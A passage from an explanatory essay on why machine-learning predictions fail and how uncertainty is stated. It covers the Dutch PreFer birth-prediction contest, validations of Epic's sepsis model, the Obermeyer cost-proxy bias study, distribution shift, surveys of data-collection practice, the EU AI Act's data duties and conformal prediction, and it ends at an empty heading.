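All 160 teams reached about the same score, but that doesn't show that the remaining error is pure chance. Suppose the variance of grades is 1 and the best R² is 0.2, which leaves an error of 0.8. The scores would be the same whether that error was all noise or was 0.5 noise and 0.3 learning error that the teams share because they learned from the same children. Some of the noise could itself come from missing variables or crude measurement.

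The teams failed on the same families, but this doesn't explain why the predictions failed either. If eviction is rare and every model gives it a low probability, every model will have a large error for the families that are evicted. To find out why predictions fail, researchers have to change something, such as the number of cases or the variables.

The organisers of a Dutch contest did this. In *PreFer*, which ran in 2024, teams used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report the results for two sources of data, a detailed survey panel and the government's registers of the whole population:

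| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases with a known outcome | 987 | about 4 million |
| Valid submissions | 69 | 11 |
| People in the data who had a new child | 22% | 15% |
| Share of the best model's "yes" predictions that were right | 91% | 55% |
| Share of new parents the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Best F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

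(F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages above it, so it is high only if both are.)

A lack of training cases can't be the main problem with the registers. The best register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 cases, and with a training set as small as the survey's, its F1 fell only from 0.59 to 0.50.

The registers lack information that the survey has. A model that used only people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64 on the survey data, and just 38% of the submissions beat it. Two of the strongest survey models became much worse when Sivak and colleagues retrained them without the intentions. The scores of 0.76 and 0.59 aren't directly comparable, since F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. But when the researchers tested the survey and register models on the same survey members, the register model still had the larger squared error, despite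 training on thousands of times as many people. Adding its predictions to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 (on a reduced set of training cases), so the registers also contain information that the survey lacks.

More complex methods did not improve predictions. A transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees. Combining the best models didn't help either. These results are weaker evidence about what today's AI could do, because the language model was a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, and the teams had little computing time inside the secure environment.

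To estimate the part due to chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions mattered. Everyone with a partner and a wish for a child tried continuously. The simulation randomly determined the month in which a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth and whose contraception failed. A model given all three characteristics reached an F1 of 0.94 for a population like the survey's if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%.

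For the registers, the gap between 0.59 and the ceiling is too large for these biological accidents to explain. This is less certain for the survey, because the 95% interval for the best model (0.68 to 0.83) overlaps the interval for the lower ceiling (0.81 to 0.92). The simulation also leaves out other kinds of chance, such as a sudden job loss or a break-up, which would lower the ceiling. But genetic or medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck. The ceiling is a useful reference point, but the gap below it doesn't measure how much predictions could improve with better data.

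The survey had another problem, which the score partly hid. Most panel members had dropped out, and the organisers knew the outcomes of only 1,382 out of 6,877. When they used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the training data, the share of people with a new child fell from 22% to 15%. The training set grew from 987 to 1,688 people, so if the percentages refer to these two sets, only about 6% of the people added had a new child. The survey outcomes were evidently more likely to be known for people who had a new child.

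Retraining on the fuller data lowered the best model's F1 from 0.76 to 0.68, probably because the test set still contained 22% new parents, so a model that had learned a more representative rate predicted too few births there. A developer who chose the training data by test score would have kept the more selective data.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Teams in a contest all get the same records and the same outcome to predict, whereas a model in daily use has to work with whatever each hospital records. The sepsis examples so far were invented, but hundreds of US hospitals use a real sepsis model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

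In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

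Epic replied in a statement that the researchers had ignored the tuning required before use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It said their threshold suited a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that administrators at its customers can see the full formula.

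The point about the threshold is correct, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank patients. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. Tuning is a better reply if it means re-estimating the model on local data, because that can change the ranking.

Singh gave a different explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He says Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but used another definition of sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way predicts which patients clinicians will recognise as septic, and the patients they overlook are labelled healthy in its training data.

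### Patients, definitions and records

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of timing by changing only which scores counted, while keeping the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis the same. In 77,582 stays at Michigan, the AUROC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment.

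In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs included such orders, so a high score often reflected what a doctor already suspected. This is a form of target leakage, which raises a model's measured performance without giving the doctor new information.

Part of the fall may have other causes. Before treatment begins, the record contains fewer test results to learn from. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score in the permitted period. A patient who stays for a week without sepsis or treatment has hundreds of scores, while one who receives antibiotics after two hours has only a few, so the healthier patient has more chances to get a high score. This could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

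The model's performance also depends on which patients a hospital treats. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of the original Epic sepsis model in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and obtained an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, by Patrick Lyons and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The two lowest values came from hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4% to 5% did. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

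A higher rate of sepsis doesn't by itself lower the AUROC, which measures how often a model ranks a septic patient above a non-septic one. The more likely reason is that the other patients in such hospitals are also very ill and look much like the septic ones. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above a seriously ill non-septic patient 80% of the time, and always above a person with a sprained ankle. Its AUROC is 0.80 on a ward where every patient is seriously ill and 0.90 in a hospital where half of the non-septic patients have sprained ankles, although it is no better at telling septic patients from other seriously ill ones.

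Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median length of stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
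| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of the cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better at ranking patients. On the same visits, the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the problem that Kamran and colleagues found has largely been fixed. The new version also did best where most visits were short, as we would expect from the sprained-ankle example.

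A given score still means different things at different hospitals, even after all four adjusted the model to their own patients. To catch 60% of the cases, Michigan would have to respond to every score of 14 or more, while Emory would have to respond only to scores of 37 or more. Nobody knows how the unadjusted model would have done, or how much of the improvement came from the adjustment.

The last row of the table concerns recording. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who became septic during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases. Part of this loss depends on how quickly the laboratory returns blood counts.

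The recorded outcome also depended partly on what clinicians did. Under Wong and colleagues' definition, a patient counted as infected only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics, so untreated sepsis didn't count. An alert can prompt a doctor to take those steps, which makes the alert more likely to look correct afterwards. Only the new version triggered alerts during the study, while the old one ran silently, so any such effect would favour the new version. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis, which suggests that the effect was small.

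The result also depends on the unit of analysis. When each visit was counted once, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When each score was counted separately, only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published AUROCs for the original model range from 0.47 to 0.83. That range reflects differences in patients, definitions, timing and records, so it isn't the uncertainty of a single quantity. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

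### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

Researchers can disagree about what counts as sepsis, but they are all trying to predict a disease. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial model that its developers had instead trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. US health systems used the model to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex needs.

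The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. Black patients at the score threshold for automatic enrolment in the programme had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients at that threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 18% to 47%.

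Testing the predictions against recorded costs could not have revealed this, because the costs were correct. In the total survey error framework, this was a validity error.

The researchers could identify the source because they had a second outcome for the same people. They trained models on the same features to predict different outcomes. Among patients with the highest 3% of scores, 14% were Black when the model predicted cost, and 27% were Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of outcome must explain the difference, since nothing else had changed.

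The number of recorded conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The true gap may therefore have been larger. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked laboratory results and blood pressure, and these too showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. But a clinic can record blood pressure only if the patient visits, and no measure in the records avoids that problem entirely.

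### Different cases or a different relation?

Patients and diseases also change after a hospital installs a model. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of inpatients who set off Epic's sepsis alert more than doubled at 24 US hospitals in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. COVID-19 also causes fever and rapid breathing, so the same readings may have implied a different risk of sepsis than before. Alert counts can't separate these explanations because they don't show which patients had sepsis.

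If the outcomes are known, one can try to separate how much of a rise in errors comes from a change in the mix of cases and how much from a change in the relation between features and outcome. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and 20% of patients are older, so its overall error rate is 12%. A few years later, half of the patients are older, and the model is wrong for 30% of older patients and still 10% of younger ones, so its overall error rate is 20%.

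With the old error rates, the new mix would have given an overall error of 15%. By this calculation, the mix accounts for 3 of the 8 extra points and the changed relation for 5. But with the new error rates, the old mix would have given 14%, so the changed relation accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 6. Both calculations are correct, because the split depends on whether one measures the effect of the changed relation in the new population or the old one.

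Jiashuo Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, made such a split for five tabular datasets, including census records from different US states. They measured the change in the relation on the kinds of cases common in both populations, which avoids an arbitrary choice between the old population and the new one. They tested 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the relation were the most common kind of shift. Earlier benchmarks had mostly concerned changes in the mix.

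The distinction matters because one popular remedy is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the new population, and this helps only when the mix of cases has changed. If the relation between features and outcomes has changed, a developer needs outcomes from the new population or the feature that explains the change. However, five datasets can't show how often each kind of shift occurs in practice, especially since the researchers chose which populations to compare.

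Such an analysis also can't show why the relation changed, because it uses only the two files. An unrecorded feature such as lactate may have a different distribution, or staff may have begun to enter diagnoses more carefully. The right response depends on the cause.

Satellite mapping provides an unusually clean example of a change in how data is recorded. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, warn map-makers that switching data suppliers between training and use creates a distribution shift, because suppliers may process the same satellite images differently. A map-maker can run the model on both suppliers' versions of the same scene. Because the land is identical, any difference between the two maps comes from the processing.

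Hospitals can sometimes do the same. If one hospital identifies sepsis from billing codes and another from test results, they could apply both definitions to the same few hundred patients' files. The number of patients classified differently would show how much of the gap between the hospitals could come from the definition alone.

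## Surveys of research practice: why data collection is left out

Researchers can compare two hospitals' definitions of sepsis only if they know what the definitions were. Machine-learning papers often leave out this kind of information. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined 164 papers on machine learning with Twitter data, most of them preprints. In 74 of these, the researchers had obtained new labels from people.

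| What a reader might want to know | Papers without the information, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Who labelled the posts | 18 |
| How many people did the labelling | 33 |
| Whether several people labelled the same post | 34 |
| What instructions they had | 35 |
| Whether they had any training | 63 |
| Where to find the labelled data | 66 |

Geiger and colleagues write that they are "not all that concerned" about the figure for training, although it looks alarming. They counted only training in which labellers could ask questions or get feedback, so a written guide or a video didn't qualify, and many tasks probably need no special training. It seems more serious that nearly two-thirds of the papers gave no figure for agreement between labellers, which is the simplest clue to how often labels are wrong.

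Geiger and colleagues reported the agreement among their own labellers. Five students labelled every paper, and on average all five gave the same answer to 67% of the questions. In a second round, with revised instructions, full agreement rose to 85%. But in that round as few as two people checked each paper, and they had a summary of the earlier answers. If each person independently gives the standard answer 92% of the time, five people will all give it 66% of the time and two people 85% of the time. The smaller number of labellers could therefore explain the whole rise. Readers can work this out only because the study reports how many people labelled each paper.

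If a paper doesn't mention a step, that doesn't prove the researchers skipped it, since authors rarely list what they didn't do and journals limit their space. The sample is also narrow. All the papers date from 2019 or earlier, and Geiger and colleagues expect medical papers to differ because medicine has strict reporting standards. So the counts show that poor reporting was common in one active area of machine learning, but not how common it was across the field or is today.

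### What developers say about data work

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for a data problem that causes further damage later in a project.

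One team in India predicted where poachers would strike. After patrollers disputed the predictions, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Another developer said that an insurer's past decisions on claims, which served as labels, were wrong 10% to 15% of the time and that nobody could correct them. Good records sometimes prevented a loss. A team working at sea took such detailed notes that the recorded time of a lunch break later helped it diagnose a fault and save much of a rare dataset.

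The 92% should not be read as a failure rate, because the researchers found participants through contacts and referrals, chose fields where data are scarce, and asked specifically about data problems. A developer with several years' experience would probably have at least one such problem to report. The timing of the problems is more informative. Those caused by changes in equipment, surroundings or behaviour took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the model was in use.

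A larger survey suggests that developers do spend effort on data, but mostly on faults they can see. In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 185 people in 24 EU countries, also recruited largely through contacts. The most common activity was filling in missing values (66%), followed by matching the data to the project's goals (54%) and verifying accuracy, for instance by checking ranges and formats (50%). When asked about problems, 43% named missing values, 41% poor documentation, 33% wrong values and 30% biased data.

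An empty cell is easy to find, but a patient for whom nobody opened a file leaves no cell to fill.

The 30% figure for biased data may be too low for a similar reason. Respondents whose teams took steps to represent groups fairly were much more likely to report biased data (a correlation of 0.58). Wang and colleagues think teams take such steps where the problem is already visible, which is plausible. But teams that look for bias are also more likely to find it, so some of the other 70% may not have looked.

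### Testing the explanations

One obvious possible explanation is the standard theory, which assumes that cases are drawn independently from one population and so has no term for how a case got into the dataset. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspects that the assumption that training cases represent future ones is "more often incorrect than correct". The theory makes data collection easy to leave out, but it doesn't prevent researchers from including it. Survey statisticians use the same probability theory and still keep a catalogue of errors (total survey error), and adding a selection factor to the formula for a prediction takes one line.

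Many researchers also work with data that someone else collected. When Geiger and colleagues tried a broader search, they mostly found theoretical papers and papers that reused public datasets, which is partly why they settled on Twitter. People who download a dataset depend on its documentation, which can be wrong. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) concerns a long-standing documentation error in the heart disease data of the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers have used for decades to compare methods.

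The use of ready-made data only partly explains why data collection is left out. The 74 Twitter papers all used labels that their own researchers had obtained, yet many omitted basic facts about those labels. Of the developers Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed, 74% had collected data from scratch. Ready-made data may do more harm through teaching. Interviewees said that their courses had used small, clean datasets and had rarely covered how to design data collection or train labellers, which left them unprepared to do this work themselves.

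The way developers test models explains more of why data collection is left out. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the most common reason for working on data quality, given by 68%, was its effect on the model's performance metrics. This is a good reason to repair faults that lower the test score, but not faults that the test data share. Fixing shared faults can even make the score worse, as it did for the best survey model in the Dutch contest on predicting births. Sambasivan and colleagues found that developers used scores such as accuracy and F1 as a stand-in for data quality, which had no standard measure. If the test score guides the work, we would expect developers to fill empty cells early and discover late that poaching attacks are missing from the data, and the two studies describe this pattern.

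Developers can sometimes measure data-collection error. Official vaccination counts revealed the error of the Facebook survey, and a hospital can trace a sample of the patients missing from its files. Karr and Ruane therefore seem too pessimistic when they list the inability to quantify data quality "at any level" among the most pressing problems, along with the inability to include it properly in statements of uncertainty. But tracing patients takes money and permission, whereas a computer can estimate sampling error from the existing file in seconds. Researchers who want a method that works on any dataset will find it very inconvenient to measure an error that requires information from outside the dataset.

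The developers mostly blamed the way credit is given. They told Sambasivan and colleagues that papers about models bring citations and jobs, while good data work goes unnoticed. The people who record the data often have even less reason to care about its quality. One health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of how well the data work was done, and eventually lost the motivation to do it.

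These are people's own accounts of their motives, so they show what people believe holds them back. Geiger and colleagues provide weak independent evidence that expectations matter. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 for how much information it gave about labelling. Among the preprints that later appeared elsewhere, the median was 0.67 for those published by two professional societies (the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for Computational Linguistics) and 0.23 for those published by the engineering society IEEE. The samples are small and the publishers cover different subjects, so the gap may have other causes. A lack of credit also doesn't easily explain why *theorists* of uncertainty leave data collection out, since they could publish a new theory of it like any other.

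Finally, people may believe that a large enough dataset makes up for poor quality. If labels flip at random and at the same rate for everyone, a larger sample does still help a model rank patients correctly, but it doesn't correct selection bias, as the vaccine surveys showed. Many of the developers in the interviews had very little data and ran into the same troubles, so the neglect can occur without this belief. Large datasets can also lead to neglect even if nobody holds the belief, because ten people can read a thousand records carefully but not a hundred million. Karr and Ruane suspect that the effort spent on quality per item of data is at an all-time low simply because there is so much data.

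Of these explanations, the test score and the difficulty of getting outside information fit the evidence best. They explain which faults developers repair, and they apply equally whether people collected their own data or downloaded it.

### Small gains on the wrong problem

Long before these surveys, the statistician Hand, who had worked for years on credit scoring, argued that the gains from new classification methods were often smaller than the errors in how researchers had set up the problem.

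The argument begins with diminishing returns. Suppose each feature has a correlation of τ with the outcome and of ρ with every other feature. The share of the outcome's variance that d features explain in a linear model is then

$$\frac{d\tau^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}$$

If each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and with every other feature, one feature explains 25% of the target's variance, two explain 33% and three explain 37.5%. No number of features can explain more than 50%, because each new one mostly repeats information the others already provide.

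Hand found something similar when he compared simple and complicated methods on ten public datasets. For each dataset, he compared the best error rate he found in the literature with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with a weighted sum of the features. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. This measure somewhat understates the gap between the methods. On one dataset, linear discriminant analysis achieved 91% of the improvement but still made almost six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% compared with 1.4%).

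He then tested whether the remaining gain would survive in practice, using the records of 92,258 people who took out two-year loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear rule and a decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, and tested both on later customers. The tree was better at first, but its advantage had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The bank can't know for certain who has repaid a two-year loan until two years have passed, so it would have started using the tree at roughly that customer, just as the advantage was fading.

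The bank's data had other faults that no choice of method could fix. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It may also count customers as defaulting once they are three months behind, and later decide that four months would be more useful. The model would then closely fit an outcome the bank no longer wants to predict.

Hand's paper appeared with replies from other researchers. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted that enthusiasts oversell new methods but denied that this rules out important progress, and gave the example of a classifier for zip codes. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed about that example and added that the problem probably changes little over time. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer more cases in which complex models failed. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence in favour of simple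 rules, but also described a way to compare classifiers that takes account of uncertainty about how common each class will be and how serious each kind of mistake will be.

The argument still holds up well for tabular data about people, as the winners' small lead in the Fragile Families Challenge suggests, but neural networks have since made gains on photographs and text that are far too large to dismiss in this way.

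### Statisticians had the same blind spot

Five years before Hand's paper, Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, accused statisticians of neglecting reality in a different way. He described one culture that assumes a particular random process generated the data and estimates its parameters, and another that treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. He put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and complained that their conclusions were about their model's mechanism rather than nature's.

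One of Breiman's examples was a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A statistician collected salaries and 25 other variables from the personnel files, fitted a linear regression, and found that gender had a statistically significant effect, which people accepted as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody had first asked whether these data could answer the question, or whether a significance test made sense when the "sample" was the entire faculty.

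This complaint is as much about data as about models, but Breiman's main remedy was to judge models by their accuracy on test data. That would reveal a badly fitting regression, but not whether the personnel files measured academic performance fairly, because the test cases would come from the same files.

McCormick (2021), in *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures*, makes the point directly. If researchers take the data as given, they can only build ever more complex models to extrapolate from what they have, or wait until better data arrive. McCormick argues that this harms both of Breiman's cultures. The statisticians whom Breiman criticised were therefore no more attentive to data collection than machine-learning researchers, apart from those who worked on surveys and official statistics. (The gap between the cultures has narrowed since. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021),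 written by statistics teachers, takes the essay's "lessened relevance today" as a sign of its success.)

Robert Groves, the survey statistician behind the total survey error textbook, named the two kinds of data in 2011, when he was director of the US Census Bureau. Researchers collect *designed data* to answer a particular question, as in a census or a survey. *Organic data* are a by-product of other activities, such as searching the web or paying by card. Organic data were already far more plentiful, and Groves wanted statisticians to combine the two.

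Designed data usually come with a record of whom the researchers tried to reach and how many didn't answer, but organic data may have no list of who is missing, because nobody chose the population. Training data often mix the two. In ImageNet, for example, the photographs are organic and the labels are designed. A hospital's files are organic data when used to train a sepsis model, since staff keep them for treatment and billing.

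### The reply from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can fairly object that they have studied bad data for decades. In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved that a program can learn from randomly flipped labels as long as fewer than half are wrong. By 2009, there was enough work on distribution shift to fill a book. Other researchers have built software to find suspicious records, and auditors have checked the labels of well-known datasets. In 2021, the entrepreneur Andrew Ng began a campaign for "data-centric AI", in which developers keep the model fixed and improve the data. The NeurIPS conference opened a separate track for papers about datasets the same year.

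There are also many proposals for documentation. Geiger and colleagues list seven, including "datasheets", "nutrition labels" and a "bill of materials" for data. By 2019 there were so many that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, had set up a working group to agree on a common format.

Machine learning researchers do study data collection, but most of this work doesn't aim to state how uncertain a prediction is. Researchers who study label noise usually want a classifier that works despite wrong labels, and those who study distribution shift want to keep a model accurate in a new hospital. A hospital may learn from a datasheet that the training records came from intensive care, but the datasheet doesn't provide a wider range around the predicted 30%. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study, notes that earlier research documented such problems individually,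 and that less is known about how practitioners connect them. It extends the question to newer training material, such as synthetic data and labels from other models.

The neglect is clearest in research on uncertainty itself. Gruber and colleagues say that this literature has "largely ignored" data production and data quality. They name one exception, a 2019 article on medical decisions in which Edmon Begoli and colleagues say that a model's uncertainty should reflect the quality of the data, the labelling, the suitability of the model and its performance in use. A survey by Jakob Gawlikowski and colleagues (2023) is a partial exception. It traces aleatoric uncertainty to errors and noise in measurement, and epistemic uncertainty partly to variation in real-world situations. But as Gruber and colleagues point out, the methods it presents don't distinguish between these sources.

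Their criticism of uncertainty quantification is therefore right, but it would be unfair if applied to machine learning in general. Poor *reporting* is a wider problem, though the evidence of its extent is limited and somewhat old.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon give developers a legal reason to look at where their data came from. It covers "high-risk" systems sold in the European Union, such as those used in education, employment and law enforcement, and requires data that are relevant, representative, complete for the intended purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also assess whether the data suit that purpose and look for possible biases.

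These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Wang and colleagues point out that completeness in the Act, unlike engineers' usual sense of the word, includes whether the data cover the right populations, so filling in missing values won't be enough. The developers in their survey most often wanted tools for automated validation (69 of 185) and for compliance with regulations (68). Software can check a date format on its own, but it needs outside figures to check whether a hospital's patients resemble those a model will serve. Collecting those figures may conflict with the EU's data protection law, which limits personal data to what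 is necessary.

The Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so it won't directly change what academics report about their labels. None of the provisions that Wang and colleagues list requires developers to include doubts about the data in the uncertainty they state with a prediction.

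## Trust: what a stated uncertainty covers and how people use it

A physician using a model may see a probability, such as a 30% risk of sepsis, or a range, such as a hospital stay of 2 to 10 days. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of the patients with a 30% prediction will develop sepsis, and for many decisions this probability is enough. If treating a patient without sepsis does 1 unit of harm and leaving a septic patient untreated does 9, then at a risk of p the average harm per patient is 1 − p with treatment and 9p without it. Treatment therefore does less harm whenever p is above 10%. A colleague who weighs the two mistakes differently can apply another threshold to the same prediction.

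A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat. Calibration also depends on the model's features. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a calibrated probability can lead an expert to a worse decision if the expert has information that the model lacks. For example, if a model gives a patient a 30% risk, but the physician knows that the patient's lactate is high and that such patients have a 50% risk, the physician should go by the 50%.

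### A range built from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, turns any model's output into ranges that contain the true value a known share of the time. For example, a hospital could use it to turn a model's prediction of how long a patient will stay into such a range.

1. The developers take 99 patients who were not in the training data and whose length of stay they know. These are the calibration cases.
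2. They note by how many days each prediction missed, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They pick the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 4 days.
4. For a new patient with a prediction of 6 days, they report a range of 2 to 10 days.

This range contains the new patient's actual stay with a probability of at least 90% if the new patient and the 99 others are exchangeable. In that case, the new patient's still unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. It is within 4 days exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a chance of 90 in 100. Ties can only raise the coverage. In general, for n calibration cases and a coverage of 1 − α, the developers pick the calibration error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

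The method also works for diagnoses. A common error score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the reported set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a patient 50% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 15% for chronic lung disease, the set contains the first two.

This argument doesn't require a good model. A bad model makes larger errors, which widen the ranges, but the coverage stays at 90%. This is an advantage over intervals that assume the model is right.

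### Where the 90% fails

The new patient has to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and a distribution shift violates this. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and twice as large in a second hospital as in the first. A range that contains 90% of outcomes in the first hospital then contains only 59% in the second. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that reweight the calibration cases, which requires knowledge of the shift, or adjust the threshold as errors come in, which requires a steady supply of outcomes.

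Wrong labels are harder to notice. The calibration outcomes come from the hospital's records, so the range covers what the hospital would record. If every blood sugar reading is 10 units too low, the range will contain 90% of the readings but probably fewer of the true values.

Even with correct records and no shift, the 90% is an average over patients. In the earlier example of a flat line fitted to a curve, the 90% range runs from about −0.17 to 0.83 when there are many calibration cases. It contains 90% of all outcomes but only about 5% of those at x = 1, where the true average is 1. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a milder example with tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection. One method's sets contained the right answer for 91% of all images, but for only about 75% of the least reliable group.

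The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples that the developers might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, the range will usually cover between 83% and 95% of future patients. With nine, the developers have to set the range by the largest error, and it will cover fewer than 80% of future patients in 13% of such samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for samples of any size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

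The percentage describes how often the sets contain the correct disease across many patients, though it is easy to misread as a probability for one patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a 95% set containing diseases B and D means the disease is B or D with 95% probability, which Hullman and colleagues call a misinterpretation. The same introduction mentions that the method sometimes produces an empty set, which has no chance of containing the disease, so the 95% can't apply to every set individually. Guarantees for each individual are impossible without assumptions about the distribution, but developers can obtain guarantees for groups chosen in advance if they have enough cases from each.

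### Which remedy for which uncertainty

A physician can see from a wide range that care is needed, but not what to do, because the right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. The table is partly based on recommendations by Barreñada and colleagues.

| Source | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Patients with the same readings have different outcomes | Choose the action with the least expected harm, or measure a new feature |
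| Estimation uncertainty | Few training patients resemble this one | Collect more cases, especially similar ones |
| Model uncertainty | The model can't represent a risk that rises at both high and low temperatures | Compare other kinds of model |
| Data-collection error | Staff miss one diagnosis in five | Standardise definitions, trace missing cases, change how staff record |
| Distribution shift | The model comes from another hospital | Test and update it on local patients |

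Barreñada and colleagues advise researchers to avoid relying on old records where possible. In a prospective study, researchers can fix the definitions and measurements before the first patient arrives. Developers can find out how much hospitals differ by training a model on data from all but one hospital and testing it on the remaining hospital.

Some evidence suggests that matching the remedy to the source of uncertainty helps. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) on choosing which cases to label next. Labelling cases with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than labelling random cases or those with high entropy, and adding cases with high noise didn't help. But choosing cases this way requires a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and software often fails to separate noise from the model's own error.

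### Handing the case to a person

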